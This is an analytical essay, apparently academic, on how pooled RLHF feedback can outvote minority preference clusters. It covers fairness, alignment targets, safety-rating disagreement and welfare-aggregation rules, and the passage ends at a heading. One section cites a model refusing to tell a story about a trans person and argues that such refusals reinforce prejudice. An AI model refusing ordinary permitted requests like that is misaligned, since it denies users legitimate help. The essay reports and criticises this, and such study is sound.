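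Coyne thinks the company does have that right on matters of style, because developers own their product and have an interest in how it talks. They have no moral need to consult anyone about whether its tone is excited or neutral. Answer length looks like the same sort of question. But Coyne thinks developers should seek binding public input on politically controversial matters, where reasonable people disagree and the decision affects the whole community. Whether to mention the Pell Grant fits neither category well. It is partly a factual question about what a particular student needs in order to pay for college, and what the majority likes to read is poor evidence about that.

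Even if one accepts the comparison with voting, pooled feedback gives people unequal votes. Influence depends on whom a company hired, who bought the product and how many pairs each person labelled, whereas in a democracy each citizen has one vote. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) treats biased participation as a separate failure from how preferences are combined. It proposes choosing a panel that meets demographic quotas, or reweighting the raters as if such a panel had been drawn.

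Fair participation would not be enough to protect the low-income applicants, however. Well under half of US undergraduates receive a Pell Grant, so even in a perfectly representative sample, other students could outvote the recipients. Coyne suggests that if annotators are supposed to help a developer find out what harms people, diversity matters more than proportional representation, because people in a given situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. Five low-income applicants explaining why they need the information would help the developer more than an exact count of such applicants.

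### When the same people keep losing

Democratic theorists call a group a persistent minority if it loses nearly every vote because the same majority forms each time. Suppose five people vote on a long series of questions. If each of them decides by tossing a coin, each is on the winning side 69 per cent of the time. If three always vote together and the other two always oppose them, the two lose every time, so although everyone still has one vote, their equality is largely formal.

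For this reason, some theorists deny that majority rule always treats people as equals. Coyne cites the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, who has argued that political equality may require counter-majoritarian institutions, such as federalism, where there is a persistent minority. Under federalism, a group that always loses nationally can decide some matters for itself.

Being outvoted repeatedly is not enough to show that someone has been wronged. A voter with eccentric opinions may lose every election for a lifetime, and few people would say that the rest of the country had treated that voter unjustly. The cases that trouble theorists usually also involve losses that affect important interests, or a division along a line such as ethnicity or religion that shapes the rest of social life.

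The two examples support this. People who prefer short answers lose about as often as any group could, because length comes up in every reply. Financial aid comes up in only a few conversations. If only frequency mattered, the people who like short answers would have the stronger complaint, which is hard to believe. The stakes must also count, and so must whether a group that loses on one matter tends to lose on others.

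There is little evidence on whether the same users are outvoted repeatedly. Users who are outvoted on response length might get their way on tone, accuracy and willingness to discuss politics. Low-income users might be outvoted on many unrelated matters at once, because the people who train and pay for assistants tend to be better off. Santurkar and colleagues found a shift against the lowest income group in one OpenAI model from 2022, which suggests this may happen, but the shift was small, and survey opinions are very different from advice about paying for college.

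### Can the losers go elsewhere?

Someone who wants short answers can type "keep it brief", and many assistants will store the instruction. This takes a few seconds, which is the best reason to think that setting the default length by majority preference wrongs nobody.

Instructing the model works for users who know what is missing, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant cannot ask the assistant to mention it. A broader request, such as "tell me about every kind of aid I might qualify for", would probably bring the grant up, but students whose parents went to college are more likely to think of making it. So students in one cluster can easily use a remedy that some students in the other cannot.

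Users can also switch to another assistant. Steingrüber and Baum examine how much this matters in their discussion of coercion. They ask whether people who set an assistant's norms coerce the users who don't share them. Their examples include an assistant that refuses to order meat and one that will not write an email in gender-sensitive language. If there is a coercer, they say, it is whoever chose the norms, with the AI as the means. Someone who argues on this basis that the public should choose the norms instead of experts has to establish four things:

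1. An assistant's norms can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Leaving the choice to experts could not avoid the problem.

The first step depends on the user's alternatives. A user who can easily buy the meat alone or through another assistant has not been coerced, any more than the customers of a vegan supermarket have. This changes if one assistant becomes the *de facto* standard for shopping, because refusing its terms would then put users at a serious disadvantage.

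Having many assistants to choose from would not help much if they all behaved alike. The default English answers that Zhang and colleagues collected from 21 models all leaned toward the same values. A religious user who dislikes one model's secular advice may find that every competitor gives similar advice. Users can often steer a model away from its defaults, so this finding doesn't show that anyone lacks an alternative, but it weakens the assumption that competing companies will offer different sets of values. Steingrüber and Baum themselves recommend safeguards against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned.

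The later steps give reasons to doubt that a better vote would solve the problem. A democratic procedure needs rules, such as equal votes or inclusive discussion, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. If it endorses only norms that everyone can accept, it may produce too few to regulate a system, and adding more again imposes norms on people who disagree. Experts could avoid coercion without any vote by ensuring that several differently aligned assistants are always available. A small cluster might prefer this, since it would still be outnumbered in a fairer election.

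The coercion argument also doesn't fit the financial-aid case, where the assistant's fault is an omission. The assistant doesn't stop anyone from applying for a grant or asking about one, and it would presumably answer a direct question. An adviser who leaves out something a client badly needs can wrong the client without restricting their freedom, particularly after inviting the client to rely on the advice. The coercion argument fits refusals much better, such as when a majority's sense of what is offensive stops a model from discussing something a minority considers ordinary.

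### Does averaging itself break a rule of fairness?

All the arguments so far depend on facts about the users, such as their needs and their alternatives. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) locates the unfairness in the training method instead. It defines procedural fairness in alignment as "preserving distinct preference signals during reward modeling", and concludes that standard RLHF violates it by averaging. If this is right, a developer could establish unfairness by inspecting the training code, without knowing which users lost out or what they lost.

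The definition seems to describe a statistical property that a procedure can have without being fair, or lack while being fair. A developer could fit a separate reward model to every cluster, which would preserve the signals perfectly, and then train the assistant on the largest cluster's model alone. This procedure would satisfy the definition even though the other clusters' preferences would have no influence on the assistant. Gopinadh and colleagues do not face this problem in their experiment, because they scored each group's responses with reward models for separate preference modes and never trained a policy shared by all the groups.

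However, merging signals is often harmless. An election merges votes into a total, and few people call elections unfair for that reason. If some annotators misread the deadline in the tenant's draft letter, averaging out their labels does not wrong them. A developer also does not wrong annotators by pooling their judgements if they were hired only to apply company policy, as in Coyne's first model of the job.

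The test also covers only signals already in the data. Procedural fairness usually concerns who gets a hearing, whether the rules apply to everyone alike, and whether people can appeal. Low-income applicants whom the company never asked have no signal to preserve, so the test misses one of their clearest complaints.

Another formulation, from Gopinadh and colleagues, is that the learning objective should not be constructed in a way that systematically disadvantages any preference group. This is closer to naming a wrong, but it needs a baseline. Weighting each person equally disadvantages small groups compared with weighting each group equally, which in turn disadvantages members of large groups. Neuman makes the general point that any charge of bias presupposes a standard, which might be equal treatment, proportionality, need or repair for past exclusion, and the formulation does not choose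 among these. Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation shows the difficulty. Its results label one group the "majority", but its three groups had 20 raters each and differed only in style, so the unequal accuracy it found cannot be explained by a larger group outvoting a smaller one.

The definition is still useful as a condition for fairness. A developer who keeps only the merged signal can't find out which group lost, or change the rule for merging after a complaint. Developers therefore have good reason to keep individual judgements, just as election officials keep ballots. Destroying the record may itself be a wrong if people are entitled to an explanation, and it makes any wrong harder to correct.

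### Which preferences have a claim?

Neuman notes that a discriminatory policy could be popular without being just, and treats preferences as evidence about what a model should do, not as the final standard. People may be misinformed or may have adapted to unfair conditions. Some low-income applicants, for example, might assume that they can't afford college and vote against reading about aid, but they would still need the information. Their claim to it rests on their interest in having it, so the claim would be just as strong if they were a misinformed majority that had voted against it.

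Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that many preferences should have no influence on a model. They propose a floor that no preference may override, which requires the model to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, they argue that models should adapt to people in two areas. The first is surface matters such as language, formality and date formats. The second is legitimate trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism, where no external benchmark makes either side plainly right and a model can serve either without breaching the floor. Answer length is a surface matter, so a model should adapt to people's preferences about it.

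Their case for a floor starts from the number of people whose preferences few developers would want to serve. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary for raising a child. They estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. A model that reproduced every group's typical view of women, other religions or outsiders would, in their phrase, give bias "a menu" rather than remove it.

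Any outvoted group can make the same complaint, whatever its preference is. People who want a model to insult an ethnic group are a statistical minority in many datasets, and training that ignores that preference does them no injustice. Such preferences are external in Dworkin's sense, and giving them weight would let some people's hostility count against other people's claims.

False beliefs are a simpler case. Someone who wants the model to confirm that vaccines are useless has no claim to that answer, but does have a claim to an answer in a language and tone they can use. Accuracy sometimes favours a minority. If three of ten annotators notice the wrong legal deadline in the tenant's letter, their judgement should prevail because it is correct.

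A floor would also help the low-income applicants. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by whether the advice achieves the user's goal, not by whether raters liked it. Advice that omits the main federal grant fails that test for a student trying to afford college, no matter how many other students find the subject dull. On this account, raters' preferences should not have determined whether the advice included the grant.

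Some of their evidence for popular preferences that breach the floor is weaker than it looks. They report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. This describes how people get jobs, and many of those respondents may resent it. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say it is never justifiable to accept a bribe at work.

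### Who sets the floor?

A floor risks moving the outvoting somewhere less visible. A small group of developers, executives or experts decides which preferences count, and the people whose preferences they exclude have lost before anyone compares two responses.

Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition. They defend it on the grounds that each part can be checked against something other than popularity: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. They believe that values such as attitudes to gender roles have no such benchmark, and that a developer can only aggregate them.

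The distinction is sound, but it doesn't appear to exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. By their count, corporal punishment in the home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could help a parent there to use it while remaining accurate, honest and law-abiding. Evidence that the practice harms children rules out this help only if the child's health is the outcome that counts, and they say that competence should be measured against the user's goal. Requiring lawfulness doesn't help gay users in the 67 countries that, according to a report they cite, criminalise consensual same-sex activity. Kazeev and Phan reply that by lawfulness they mean the even and predictable application of rules, not obedience to every statute, but a cruel law can also be applied predictably.

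The floor also needs a moral principle, such as equal standing or a prohibition on serious harm to others, to protect people in these cases. This would be a good addition, but it would no longer be possible to claim that every part of the floor has an external benchmark, so the question of who decides would return.

Their modest answer is that developers should publish the floor in numbered versions, with reasons, and that affected communities, researchers and regulators should be able to challenge it. They also say no new institution is necessary, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. These can test whether a model complies, but it is less clear that an outvoted group could use them to change the standard.

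Steingrüber and Baum describe a mixed arrangement that may suit the problem better. The public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add ones that people had missed or veto particular ones. Low-income applicants could then put financial aid on the list without a majority, and a veto could stop a hostile group from adding its prejudices. The experts would still have power, however, and if they mistook a minority's reasonable view for a prejudice, that minority would be worse off than under a vote.

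### Protected groups and clusters of taste

Discrimination law avoids part of this difficulty by naming in advance the traits that matter. The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. Protection does not depend on a group's size, so the law protects women as well as small ethnic groups. A group of people identified only by clustering preference data has no legal status of its own, however badly a model serves them.

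The Act also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can defend the rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A developer's policy of training on its customers' pooled preferences could be such a rule, and a claimant would not have to prove that the developer intended harm. US law has a similar doctrine, disparate impact, in areas such as employment, but an executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority.

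Low income is not on the British list or in the main US civil-rights statutes, although French law has covered vulnerability due to a person's economic situation since 2016. The financial-aid example is the more serious of the two, but British law might not cover it. The applicants would need an indirect argument, for instance that most of the students who lose out belong to a particular ethnic group.

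Being outvoted on a preference that seems trivial can also be a fairness harm. Some people who ask for short answers have dyslexia or another condition that makes long texts hard to read, but in the comparison data their choices look the same as those of people in a hurry. If the condition amounts to a disability, British service providers have a duty to make reasonable adjustments, and a preference for brevity may then be part of a legal claim.

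## Is it also an alignment failure or a safety harm?

An alignment failure is a failure to conform to the alignment target, so whether following the majority counts as one depends on the target. The admissions assistant leaves out the Pell Grant because most customers would rather not read about it. This is an alignment failure if the company wanted the assistant to help every applicant pay for college, but not if the company wanted an assistant that its customers rate highly.

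Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for AI alignment: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as shown by their behaviour, preferences if they were rational and well informed, interests, and moral values. Most of his comparison concerns one person and one AI system. A developer with millions of users must also decide whose intentions or interests count. For outvoted users, the targets that matter most are the developer's intention, average utility, each user's own interests, and principles that people could agree on.

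### What is the model supposed to do?

Researchers often define alignment as a system doing what its creators intend. By that definition, a model that follows the majority of annotators is aligned if its developer wanted one house style and hired the annotators to apply it, but not if the developer wanted to serve many kinds of user. Often the developer's intention won't determine whether the model is aligned, because the developer never considered what the model should do when groups have conflicting preferences.

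*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats annotators' choices as evidence about a criterion the developer has set, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A model that follows the majority fails to meet that criterion whenever most annotators misjudge what it requires.

If the target is average utility, the answer depends on how much the smaller cluster cares. Pooled comparisons record the strength of preferences poorly, so training can miss the target without the developer noticing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that annotators' answers may not measure welfare or overall value. For example, if users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, their answers measure enjoyment and leave out the copyright holders' claims.

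A target based on each user's own interests is much harder to meet, because a single default will almost always give some users less than they could have had. It can even fail the majority, since people may choose flattering or comfortable replies that do them no good. But Gabriel notes that people are not entitled to everything that is in their interest. Stealing may benefit a thief, for example. So a model can miss this target without wronging anyone.

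Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more manageable version, in which a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what a person wants, and it helps them make an informed choice. By that standard, an assistant fails if it ignores a request for brevity, or if it leaves out the main federal grant when a student asks how to afford college. A long reply is not a failure if the person gave no sign of wanting a short one.

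The remaining target is a set of principles that people could accept despite their different values. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into AI would impose it on them. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles. One is to start from human rights, which people support for different reasons. Another is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People who did not know whether they were rich or poor would probably reject an assistant that hides financial aid from those who need it. They might well accept long replies as a default, provided anyone could change it. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

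Following the majority can sometimes meet this target, because people could agree to settle some matters by voting. Gabriel includes voting and other forms of social choice among his possible fair procedures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer standards that the people affected negotiate and that can be justified to each of them. Where no real agreement exists, they suggest using the norms people would hypothetically agree to. But somebody must judge what those norms are, and a small cluster may have no more influence over that judgement than it had over the reward model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that when an AI system barely affects outsiders, people who disagree can simply use different systems. That works well for disagreements about reply length, but less well for students who do not know what their assistant leaves out.

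### Aligned for whom?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is always relative to somebody. LaCroix uses the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who may not act as the principal wants. An AI model is the agent, and its principals can include the developer, users, regulators and anyone else affected. A model may be well aligned for one principal and badly aligned for another.

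LaCroix describes three axes along which alignment can go wrong, and the admissions assistant could go wrong on all of them:

- **Objectives:** the company trains on raters' approval, which is only a proxy for useful advice.
- **Information:** once the company has pooled the comparisons, it cannot see that low-income applicants were the ones who lost.
- **Principals:** the paying customers and the applicants who need aid want different things, and the company has served the customers.

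Progress on one problem does not guarantee progress on another. If the company recorded who chose what, it would learn which applicants lost out, but it could still decide to please its customers instead.

The framework explains why two people can disagree about whether the same assistant is aligned. It also implies that every shared assistant is misaligned for somebody, since some user always wants something different, so the phrase "alignment failure" conveys little by itself. LaCroix accepts that alignment is a matter of degree and recommends asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. A critic of pooled training should therefore say for whom the model is misaligned and how badly it serves them.

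### Missing the target and wronging someone

Whether the model misses its stated target is a separate question from whether the smaller cluster's loss wrongs anyone. Both can be true, or only one of them, or neither.

| | The loss wrongs someone | The loss wrongs nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **The model misses its stated target** | A company promises advice suited to each applicant's needs, but its assistant omits the Pell Grant. | A publisher wants a poetry tool that writes in many styles, but after training it nearly always rhymes. |
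| **The model meets its stated target** | A company wants only to please its average customer, and omitting the grant does so. | A company wants detailed replies by default, and users who prefer short ones can ask for them. |

The top left case is both an alignment failure and a fairness harm. The publisher's tool is only an alignment failure. It gives readers of free verse less than the publisher intended, but they have plenty of other poems to read.

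In the bottom left case the target is wrong, so better training would not help. A more accurate reward model would make the assistant omit the grant more reliably. Somebody at the company has to change what the assistant is for, which is probably a different person's job from improving its training.

These answers depend on how well the target is stated. A company whose model ignores a cluster could claim afterwards that it had aimed only at average satisfaction, and by that target the model would not count as an alignment failure. A target such as "be helpful" is also too vague for any test to show that the model missed it. The company would need to state the target before training, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the model met it.

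The bottom left case also disappears if the target already includes fairness. Under Gabriel's values-based target, a model should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. If that definition forbids the omission, a model that wrongs low-income applicants has missed its target. Someone who adopts this target will call the omission an alignment failure, while someone who defines alignment by the developer's intention may call it only a fairness harm. They could still agree on every fact about the assistant and on how bad the omission is. If fairness is kept out of the definition of the target, the company can use its separate answers about fairness and alignment to tell whether it needs better training or a better target.

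### Do people see the same dangers?

Being outvoted may also put someone in danger, and annotators disagree about what is dangerous as well as about style. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and asked all of them to rate every conversation. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups.

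Measured by inter-rater reliability, which usually discounts agreement due to chance, Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than raters in the other groups did. On a simpler measure, the share of raters who gave the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The two measures can rank groups differently because people who call nearly everything safe will often agree by chance.

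These figures measure agreement within each group, so they do not show which group saw more danger. Aroyo and colleagues cite better evidence on that point from Goyal and colleagues, who found that African American raters and LGBTQ raters rated toxicity significantly differently from raters in neither group.

A later study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also tested how such differences affect a trained model. It recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a small model without safety filtering.

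Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic and 20.9 per cent less stereotypically biased than women did. Black participants rated them 58 per cent more sensitive and 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 28 and 27 per cent higher than liberals did on the same two measures. Age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. The percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably refer to odds. If half of women called a response toxic, 18 per cent lower odds would mean that about 45 per cent of men did.

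Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different subsets of the ratings. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. The way the researchers handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
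|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Part of this advantage may come from more data. The full set held 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of them, so the unanimous set probably covered only about 260 responses.

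The amount of data probably does not fully explain why majority voting did worse, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did nearly as well as keeping them all. Suppose two raters strongly disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees, giving ratings of 1, 1 and 5. A majority vote records a 1. The average is 2.3, which the researchers would round to 2, so the third rating still has a small effect. Majority voting may also have left fewer usable responses, since there will often be no majority when about three raters choose among five ratings.

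Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety, but their results support a narrower claim, that a developer loses useful information by discarding dissent. Averaging, which merges dissenters' ratings with everyone else's, worked about as well as keeping those ratings separate. The comparison between men and women even suggests that inclusion can conflict with low toxicity. If women's ratings produce less toxic models than men's, adding men's ratings to a women-only set would presumably make the model somewhat more toxic.

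The choice of judge matters too. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, may apply the same standards as liberal or White raters. Its scores matched those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but members of each group were not asked whether the trained models seemed safer or more sensitive to them.

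### When the outvoted person is giving a warning

Suppose a user asks how to keep a flat warm during a power cut, and one of two responses suggests bringing a charcoal barbecue indoors. Nine out of ten annotators prefer it because it is practical and clearly written. The tenth picks the other response, knowing that burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which can kill in a closed room. The comparison data show a nine-to-one split, as they would if the tenth annotator had merely disliked the writing.

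A preference for short replies is not mistaken just because few people share it, and it gives other people no reason to change what they read. Ignoring it leaves the people who hold it worse off. A warning is a claim about the world, so if it is correct, it is correct for everyone, and the nine annotators would want the model to heed it. Ignoring it can hurt anyone who follows the advice. The barbecue reply is therefore a safety harm, even though it isn't unfair to any particular group.

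The usual reason for trusting a majority on factual questions does not apply if most people have never heard of the danger. Adding more annotators from the same population would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Some dangers mainly affect one group. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite sexually demeaning images, rhetoric that excludes trans people, and antisemitic tropes. They argue that if most annotators are insensitive to these, a model trained on the pooled labels will almost certainly cause harm. They add that weighting all annotators equally may be an epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. They suggest remedies such as choosing annotators from the people most directly affected, who tend to be better informed, and giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection.

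Giving one person that much power would cause many false alarms in a large panel. If each of 104 raters independently had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless conversation, about 88 per cent of harmless conversations would receive at least one flag. False alarms can also hurt the groups the rule is meant to protect. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) mention a model that refuses to tell a story about a trans person, and argue that such refusals can reinforce the prejudice that some people are not a fit subject for discussion.

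It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to investigate. The developer could ask the annotator what the danger is and have someone with relevant knowledge check. The DICES rating form partly did this, because raters indicated which kind of harm they saw. Checking works well for a danger like carbon monoxide but is harder for a demeaning phrase, because much of the evidence is how the people it describes react.

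### Narrow and broad definitions of safety

Developers have counted some kinds of bias as harms for years. In a 2021 paper quoted by Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless. By their definition, a harmless system is not "offensive or discriminatory, either directly or through subtext or bias". But when Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons of AI responses in 2022, they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, so the crowdworkers' pooled judgement determined what counted as discrimination.

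DICES, which came largely from Google researchers, listed political affiliation, brand endorsement and "unfair bias" among its safety categories. It defined unfair bias as inciting hatred against a person or group. An assistant that recommended a brand of shoes could therefore count as unsafe, while one that gave poor students worse advice than rich ones would pass the bias question. Under Anthropic's criteria, the worse advice would most naturally count as unhelpful, although "discriminatory" might be broad enough to cover it.

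The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities, including some that have already caused documented harm. Outvoting minority preferences fits this scope awkwardly, because pooled feedback has the same effect on small, old models as on the most capable ones. The best argument for including it would be that people rely more on capable models, so bad advice from them does more damage.

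Under EU law, it matters less whether discrimination is a safety problem. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination. A European regulator can therefore treat discrimination by an AI system as a threat to rights without first showing that the system is unsafe.

One reason to define safety narrowly is that people should be able to use the word to decide when to stop. Gabriel observes that AI systems could be safe and reliable and still be far from what is best. If every shortfall in service made a model unsafe, no shared model would be safe, and an executive who received a report of a safety problem could not tell from it whether people were at risk or merely annoyed. A broad definition can also work against minorities. The political category in DICES included engaging with any controversial topic, so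 people whose religion or family life is controversial could find that a "safe" assistant avoids discussing it.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue for a broader definition. They draw on system safety, an engineering field with decades of experience of accidents involving software. Its practitioners examine how people use a system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it, because they do not believe software design alone can make it safe. An annotator sees a reply out of context, where a list of college costs that omits a grant looks harmless. The damage occurs only when a student with no other adviser relies on the list. A narrow definition can also reflect the experience of its writers, who may never have faced the dangers it leaves out.

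A definition based on consequences can accommodate the strongest parts of both arguments. Under this definition, worse service is a safety harm when it exposes someone to serious injury or loss that adequate service would have prevented. That includes medical advice that is accurate for most patients but dangerous for a small group, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate, but for most people it excludes unwanted long replies. The missing grant is a borderline case because giving up college is a serious loss that many people would not call a matter of safety.

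### What changes with the label

A company that treats a fault as a safety failure has a reason to delay releasing a model or restrict its use. If it treats the same fault as a matter of preference, it is more likely to release the model and offer a setting for reply style later. The label may also affect how the company looks for faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice to 2 per cent of users and good advice to everybody else. The company could miss the problem if it looked only at the average quality score, which would be 98 per cent, but it would find the problem if it searched for the worst outcomes.

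Calling the problem an alignment failure also suggests that the engineers who trained the model should fix it, while calling it a fairness harm points more towards whoever chose the target and decided whose feedback to collect. LaCroix places responsibility with institutions, and wants affected communities to be able to contest how developers set objectives and evaluate systems. Whichever label applies, a company cannot simply blame its annotators. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that those who deploy an AI system must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they achieve it.

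Calling something a safety problem can also reduce the influence of the people it affects, if the company then lets specialists decide what the model may say. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warn that choosing which requests a model should refuse, without involving users or their representatives, risks paternalism and cultural imposition. If a group persuades a company to take its warning seriously, the company might respond by making the model refuse to discuss the subject.

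## What could equal importance mean?

A company that wants to give an outvoted group's preferences equal importance has to say what it will make equal. It could give equal weight to every person or to every cluster. It could do as much as possible for the worst-served group, or give each cluster what it prefers in proportion to its size. These rules can produce very different models even when nobody disputes what each cluster wants.

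Suppose an assistant has 100 users, 80 in cluster A and 20 in cluster B. One of them writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Users in A want a secular reply and users in B want one that affirms their faith, but both groups would be fairly happy with a reply that offers some of each.

| Response | Utility to each member of A | Utility to each member of B |
|---|---|---|
| a: secular | 1 | 0 |
| b: religious | 0 | 1 |
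| c: some of each | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If everyone picks the reply they prefer, reply *a* wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so a model trained on the pooled comparisons without a KL penalty gives reply *a* every time.

### Six rules applied to one example

Let w_u be cluster u's share of the users, U_u the average utility its members get from the policy, and K the number of clusters. Four of the rules choose the policy that maximises a formula:

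$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Equal weight per person:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_u w_u\,U_u\\
\text{Equal weight per cluster:}\quad & \textstyle\frac{1}{K}\sum_u U_u\\
\text{Maximin:}\quad & \min_u\, U_u\\
\text{Nash welfare, weighted by share:}\quad & \textstyle\prod_u U_u^{\,w_u}
\end{aligned}$$

A fifth rule, the proportional lottery, picks each cluster's favourite response with probability w_u. The sixth gives each cluster the response its members value most.

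| Rule | Policy | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | Always a | 1 | 0 |
| Equal weight per cluster | Always c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maximin | Always c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nash welfare, weighted by share | a half the time, c half the time | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Proportional lottery | a 80% of the time, b 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Separate responses | a for A's members, b for B's | 1 | 1 |

Under equal weight per person, a member of B counts as much as a member of A. Option a wins with an average utility of 0.8, against 0.6 for c, so B gets nothing. Equal weight per cluster makes each member of B count four times as much as each member of A. Then a and b both average 0.5, and c wins with 0.6. Maximin also picks c, because it gives each cluster 0.6, while the best alternative, alternating between a and b, gives each 0.5.

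Nash welfare multiplies utilities instead of adding them, so a policy that leaves any cluster with zero scores zero. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are the same, but the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare prefers the first. (Nash learning, the training method, is a different idea that also takes its name from the mathematician John Nash.)

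In the 80/20 example, a policy that gives c with probability q and a otherwise is worth 1 − 0.4q to A and 0.6q to B. Setting the derivative of the product's logarithm to zero gives 0.32/(1 − 0.4q) = 0.2/q, so q is 0.5. This policy is better for B than the proportional lottery and no worse for A. The lottery gives b in a fifth of its responses, and b is worth nothing to A, while the Nash mixture uses c, which is worth something to both A and B.

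Part of this advantage holds generally. At the Nash optimum, moving a little probability to any response y cannot raise the product, which means that

$$\sum_u \frac{w_u\,V_u(y)}{U_u} \le 1$$

where V_u(y) is the utility of y to cluster u. If no utility is negative and y is B's favourite, B's term alone cannot exceed 1, so B gets at least w_B times the utility of its favourite. Every cluster therefore gets at least what it would get from having its way for its share of the time and nothing otherwise. How much more it gets depends on the compromises available. If c were worth less than 0.5 to both clusters, Nash welfare would pick the same 80/20 lottery.

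### Between the average and the worst-served group

Average utility, Nash welfare and maximin are points on a single scale. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, use a standard family of welfare functions in which one number, written here as θ, sets how much the developer dislikes inequality:

$$W_\theta = \Big(\sum_u w_u\,U_u^{\,1-\theta}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\theta}}$$

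At θ = 0 this is average utility. As θ approaches 1 it becomes Nash welfare, and as θ grows without limit it becomes maximin. In the example, raising θ shifts the policy smoothly from a to c.

| θ | How often the policy gives c | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| No limit | Always | 0.60 | 0.60 |

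The formula does not determine which θ is fair. It also leaves the weights open, because a developer can use any θ while counting clusters instead of people. For example, *TriAlign* (2026), a method for keeping personalised models consistent about facts, defines Nash welfare as a product with one equal factor per social group, whatever the group's size. Applied to the 80/20 example, such a product would always pick c, as maximin does.

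A developer must also choose whether to apply the formula to each response separately or to the average over many responses. Sorensen and colleagues define their welfare function for a single response. Scored this way, a and b both get zero under Nash welfare, because each leaves one cluster with nothing, so the policy always gives c. The mixture in the table appears only if B's good replies can make up for its bad ones. Averaging seems reasonable when the same people use an assistant every day, but less so when a single reply matters a lot, since a person who gets the wrong one may have no later reply to make up for it.

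### Proportional chances and the limits of pairwise data

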